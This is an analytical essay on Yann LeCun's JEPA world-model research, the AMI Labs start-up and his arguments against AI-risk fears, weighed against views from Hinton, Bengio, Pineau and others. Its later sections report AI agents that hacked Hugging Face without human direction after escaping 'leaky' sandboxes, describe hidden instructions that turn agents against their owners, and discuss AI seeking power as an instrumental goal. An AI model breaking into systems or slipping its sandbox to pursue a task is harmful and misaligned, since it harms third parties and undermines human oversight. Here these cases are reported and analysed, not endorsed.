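The team tried this on robot arms in two laboratories that had contributed no training data. The arms picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80 per cent of trials, and did the same with a box in 65 per cent. These are good results for so little robot data, and they support LeCun's view that a machine can learn a great deal by watching. But each laboratory ran only ten trials per task, and the researchers supplied pictures of the intermediate steps, which LeCun's higher layers should work out. Planning took about 16 seconds per action, which is slow for a robot, although *From Generation to Simulation* notes that planning by generating video took about four minutes.

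Results were still modest in early 2026. *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026) called the performance of earlier JEPA planners "promising yet still limited". Terver and colleagues then examined the encoder, the predictor, the training objective, the planner and the context length separately. By combining the best choices, they beat two strong rival systems, according to *GURU*. But Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reported that papers from LeCun's circle in late May showed that current models "stay brittle".

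The largest test so far came from FAIR in October. For *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) trained predictors of 22 million to 8 billion parameters on 15,022 hours of video from 12 kinds of robot. They found that the prediction error L depends on the amount of computing used in training, C, according to

L(C) = A · C^(α − γ ln C) + E,

where E is the error that no amount of computing removes, and A, α and γ are constants fitted to the results. Similar laws let developers of LLMs forecast what a bigger model will gain before they pay for it. The law held for models beyond the range used to fit it, and lower error went with more successful planning. The encoder mattered as well, since predictors built on the original V-JEPA 2 encoder didn't improve in this predictable way, and the team had to use a newer version.

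Models with fewer than 2 billion parameters often opened the gripper by accident and dropped the object. In simulation, only models with at least 2 billion parameters, trained with more than 10²² arithmetic operations, could handle objects in tasks that required planning further ahead than the next immediate improvement. RoboJEPA needs only one picture of the final goal, which is an advance on V-JEPA 2-AC, but its tasks are still reaching, grasping, lifting, pushing and moving objects, which are much simpler than planning a trip to Paris.

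RoboJEPA also leaves out much of LeCun's design. It uses at most the last eight time steps, so it has no lasting memory, and it predicts only one future. Its planner minimises only the distance between the predicted final state and the goal picture, with no guardrail objective. The experiments are good evidence that JEPA world models can guide a robot arm, but they did not test whether guardrails would keep it safe.

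### AMI Labs

LeCun is now pursuing the design at AMI Labs, a company named after advanced machine intelligence that he co-founded in Paris in December 2025. He is its executive chairman, according to LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026), and Alexandre LeBrun is chief executive. Michael Rabbat, who worked on V-JEPA 2 at Meta, leads its research on world models.

In March 2026 the company raised $1.03 billion from investors including Bezos Expeditions, Nvidia and Samsung, at a valuation of $3.5 billion. It was the largest seed round for a European start-up at the time. The company aims to build systems that understand the physical world, remember, plan and remain controllable, which closely follows the 2024 slides. It intends to develop them with companies in manufacturing, biomedicine and robotics. Its first partner is Nabla, which LeBrun also leads. Nabla makes software that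 writes up medical consultations.

AMI Labs doesn't expect to sell a product for about five years. In September 2026 Rabbat told a conference that the company was in a "research and building phase" and was not publicly discussing product plans, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report.

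## How did the speakers answer fears about AI, and how have their answers fared?

LeCun's surviving remarks from the panel are about how far AI still had to go, and don't mention extinction or catastrophe. He told the guests that AI had passed the bar exam, then asked, "But where is my self-driving car?" Any teenager, he said, can learn to drive in about 20 hours of practice, mostly without causing accidents. The cars that came closest to driving themselves had needed hundreds of thousands of hours of data and a great deal of engineering, and they still didn't drive like a person. He concluded that researchers were missing "something really, really big" and that human-level AI was "not around the corner", as Sama quotes him.

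Days later, LeCun said he expected AGI to be at least five years away, as The Decoder reported in *Meta's Yann LeCun says he expects AGI "clearly not in the next 5 years"*. That period ends in December 2028. He expected machines as intelligent as a dog or a cat to come first.

Neither remark is a reason to think advanced AI will be safe. They are reassuring only if AI won't be dangerous until machines match people. LeCun made the rest of his case in interviews before and after the event.

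### Driverless cars

The line about cars was a little out of date even in 2023. Waymo, a taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, was already carrying paying passengers in driverless cars in Phoenix and San Francisco. By September 2026 it served 14 cities, according to Compton (2026) in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*. Hubbard (2026) reported in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that it gave 1,528,823 driverless rides in California alone that month, about 51,000 a day, but that its cars now drive nearly half their miles there without passengers. Yet LeCun told an AI summit in India in February 2026 that "we don't even have self-driving cars", according to the transcript in dig.watch's *Fireside Conversation* (2026).

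LeCun's claim about learning holds up better. No car has taught itself to drive in the 20 hours a teenager needs, though dig.watch's summary of the talk says millions of hours of driving data are now available. The comparison is unfair to the car, because a 17-year-old has probably already spent something like 90,000 hours watching the world, given LeCun's estimate that a child has been awake for 16,000 hours by the age of four. LeCun would accept this, since he thinks people use those hours to learn the world model that lets them learn to drive in 20 more.

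But a machine can be useful or dangerous without learning like a person. In talks in May 2023, just after leaving Google, Hinton pointed out that many copies of one neural network can learn from different experiences and then share what they have learned, which people can't do. A driving program needs its enormous amount of practice only once, because it can then be copied to every car in the fleet. Slow learning costs the developer money, but it doesn't make the finished system weaker.

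### Pineau's populations of AIs

In the anniversary essay for Meta, Pineau expected "numerous and diverse populations of AIs" on many platforms, rather than a single AGI. The essay includes a promise to build AI responsibly but doesn't discuss extinction, and we can't infer her views from LeCun's confidence on that subject.

By early 2026 Pineau had become chief AI officer at Cohere, a company that builds language models and software agents for businesses. She spoke on the Masters of Scale podcast episode *The "ChatGPT moment" for agentic AI* just after spending a weekend looking into OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that can answer its owner's email or book flights. People had created about 150,000 of these agents within days, and the agents had begun to exchange information and try to hand work to one another. Pineau said developers usually build an agent as if it will be alone in a world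 that doesn't change. She gave the example of Waymo cars circling in a parking lot, unable to leave because they were caught in a "pathological loop" with each other.

AIs are now numerous, but it is less clear that they are "diverse", because many agents run on the same few models. Pineau did not present the large number of agents as a safeguard. She expected OpenClaw to expose new ways of doing harm, including hidden instructions that make an agent act against its owner, and she thought developers would find many of them only after releasing agents at scale. She saw that as a reason to release early, while there was still time to learn.

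### Can a machine learn enough from text?

In an interview with TIME in January 2024, LeCun said that LLMs don't understand the physical world, can't really reason, lack the working memory that people have, and can plan only the kinds of thing their training covered. He blamed the training data, and offered a calculation. An LLM learns from about 10 trillion tokens of about two bytes each, while the optic nerve carries about 20 million bytes a second:

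text: 10¹³ × 2 = 2 × 10¹³ bytes

four years of sight: 16,000 × 3,600 × 20,000,000 ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁵ bytes

The child has received more than 50 times as much. The interviewer objected that the text contains the history of human knowledge, while the child has learned some basic facts about space and language. LeCun answered that most human knowledge never gets written down.

The calculation is weaker than it looks because it counts every byte a child sees, and much of that data teaches nothing new, since one moment of vision is nearly identical to the next. LeCun's ratio has also changed. In July 2025 he said that the child had seen about as much data as the biggest LLMs had read, according to dig.watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025). He was still using the comparison a year later at a conference in Paris, according to Dina's *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026).

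Tests of AI vision support him better. *HumanSightBench* (2026) found consistent weaknesses using 2,876 questions about things people see easily, in seven categories ranging from reading text in a picture to visual tracking. Its developers removed ambiguous questions and checked the answers so that mistakes would reflect poor sight rather than a misunderstood task.

*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorted 8,573 failures by 24 models and traced 53 per cent to perception, most often a missed clue or a misidentified object or person. Another 41 per cent came from failing to infer something the picture didn't show, such as an earlier event or what lay behind an obstacle. Those inferences are the part of the tests closest to what LeCun means by a world model. Faulty logic explained only 5 per cent.

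LeCun correctly predicted where AI would be weak, but he may have overestimated how much it would matter, because much important work, including programming, needs little or no eyesight. The results also don't show whether AI needs a new design such as JEPA or just better training on images.

### Would an intelligent machine want power?

LeCun called it a fallacy that an intelligent system would want to take control. He told TIME that the smartest people have no wish to be anyone's boss, and he counted himself among them. He said evolution gave some humans a drive for power because humans are a social species with hierarchies, while orangutans live mostly alone and don't have it. He argued that an AI would have the goals people gave it, and that nobody would buy one that wanted to dominate them. The interviewer replied that people with the urge to dominate do end up in power, and that humans,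 rather than orangutans, are the dominant species.

Those are good retorts, but they don't refute LeCun's main point, that a machine wouldn't inherit an ape's ambitions. Hinton's and Bengio's arguments don't depend on such ambitions, because a machine could seek power for its usefulness without enjoying it. Hinton argued in his May 2023 talks that a system able to set its own intermediate goals would have reason to seek more control, since control helps with almost anything. Bengio made a similar case that month in an essay, *How Rogue AIs May Arise*. Byrnes's objection to LeCun's hard-wired costs applies the same reasoning to LeCun's own design.

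Bengio and LeCun have since reached opposite conclusions about what kind of AI to build. LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio founded in 2025, is trying to make AI that explains and predicts without pursuing goals of its own. LeCun wants to give every system an objective and use guardrails to keep it safe.

If a person with the urge to dominate gives an AI that goal, LeCun said, "it's my good AI against your bad AI", much as police deal with criminals. The interviewer pointed out that police have a monopoly on force, which they wouldn't have if anyone could download a powerful AI. LeCun answered that many Americans own powerful weapons too, but he agreed that this was a serious danger to them, which weakened his example. He also assumed that the good AI would be smarter, which doesn't help much where attacking is easier than defending.

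Events in 2026 tested the argument about goals. In July, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without a person directing them. It was one of a string of incidents with rogue AI. In an interview with Forlini (2026), *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, LeCun said he had "zero concerns" about such incidents: "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do."

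He meant this as reassurance, and it does count against the idea that the agents had turned on their makers. But it is close to what Hinton had predicted. If an agent will break into another company's computers while doing what it was told, giving it a harmless goal isn't much protection. Trying to take power from people would be a far bigger step, and these incidents are not evidence that any system has attempted it.

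### Can engineers fix the dangers as they appear?

LeCun argues that engineers will learn to prevent AI accidents. In 2023 he compared LLMs to a car that does three miles an hour and crashes often. A faster car is scarier, he said in Fast Company Middle East's *Why Meta's Yann LeCun isn't buying the AI doomer narrative*, but brakes, seat belts and airbags can also make it safer. At VivaTech in 2026, French Tech Journal reported, he gave the example of email, which brought spam and scams that he said people then fixed.

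In July 2025, LeCun said an AI system was about as likely to do something dangerous to people as your next jetliner was to blow up. The organisers had hoped Hinton would debate him on stage, but this fell through, so the moderator, Nicholas Thompson of The Atlantic, raised the objections instead. Thompson said aviation was one of the most regulated industries in the world, while AI had hardly any regulation. LeCun replied that AI for medical diagnosis or driving does need official approval, and that chatbots don't because the risk of major harm is small. He admitted that designing the right objectives and guardrails was "not a solved problem", according to dig.watch.

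Aircraft became safe partly because investigators studied crashes and manufacturers changed their designs. That approach works as long as every accident is small enough to recover from, and Hinton and Bengio doubt this will be true of AI. LeCun expects plenty of warning, because he thinks machines will reach the level of a rat or a cat before they reach ours. But AI hasn't progressed in that order. It can now prove theorems and break into computers, while no robot gets around a house as well as a cat does. Perrigo, who conducted the TIME interview, wrote afterwards that AIs "don't have to be superintelligent to be dangerous", and the hacking incidents support his point.

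LeCun called those incidents "totally preventable" and blamed "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the sealed environments in which companies test agents. He may well be right, and Forlini notes that an OpenAI safety researcher had complained that week about the labs' grasp of cybersecurity. But the alignment plan in LeCun's 2024 slides relied on trial and error in sandboxes. If well-funded labs with capable engineers build leaky ones, his plan is riskier than he made it sound.

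He has also softened his view of fine-tuning, which his 2024 slides rejected as a route to safety. On 12 October 2026 he told reporters in Seoul that developers could fine-tune LLMs not to give dangerous answers, according to a Korean report, 박 (2026), *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. He also dismissed an AI takeover as science fiction and opposed slowing development, which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for in September.

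LeCun told Forlini that Amodei was "deluded", and that paranoia was driving people in AI companies who belong to effective altruism, a philosophical movement much concerned with AI risk. This explanation is hard to apply to Hinton and Bengio, who came to fear AI after decades of building neural networks alongside LeCun, though it might explain some other people's fears.

### The exception for mathematics and code

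On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He found the proof with Claude, Anthropic's AI, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). According to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, the proof was soon verified by the community behind Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

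Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of LLMs, called this result "truly, genuinely amazing" but denied that AGI had arrived. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) argued that a machine that matched people wouldn't have needed Alpöge, who had worked with Claude for months. Marcus also made two complaints that don't affect the proof's correctness. He said that it filled 250,000 pages, which he called "hardly elegant", and that nobody had yet drawn general lessons from it about how to do mathematics.

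LeCun had already made an exception for results like this. In Seoul, five weeks before the proof, he said that AI merely replayed existing human knowledge except in mathematics and software. In those fields, he explained in his writing with Manyika, a model can produce many candidate proofs or programs and a computer can check which of them work, so the system can grade itself. For most other questions, a person has to do the grading.

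But he has made his broader claim about LLMs difficult to refute. He said in July 2025 that something will reach human level, but that by then "we will not be able to call them LLMs anymore". He already says that models that generate many answers and select the best are no longer pure LLMs. By that definition, a machine built mostly from a language model could match people at everything without proving him wrong.

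LeCun's forecast is easier to test, and it has two years left. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind and is more hopeful about current methods, said in January 2026 that human-level AI was five to ten years away (Fortune, 2026), which is also outside LeCun's window. LeCun said in July 2025 that it might come within a decade, but that just getting onto a good path to it would take at least five years. In February 2026 he was asked about a higher bar, AI becoming the smartest mind humanity has known, and said "possibly not" in his lifetime. All these estimates came before the Riemann proof, which forecasters had expected in about 2035.

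Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for more than two decades that superhuman AI could kill everyone, thinks LeCun's exception covers the most dangerous case. Mowshowitz quotes him arguing that the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including making better AI. Much AI research can be tested this way, because researchers can change the training code, run it and measure whether the new model does better. LeCun believes that human-level AI still needs a few new concepts, and it is harder to write a test for whether an idea is worth years of work. But even a system that couldn't learn to drive in 20 hours might find some of those concepts if it could run and score thousands of experiments.
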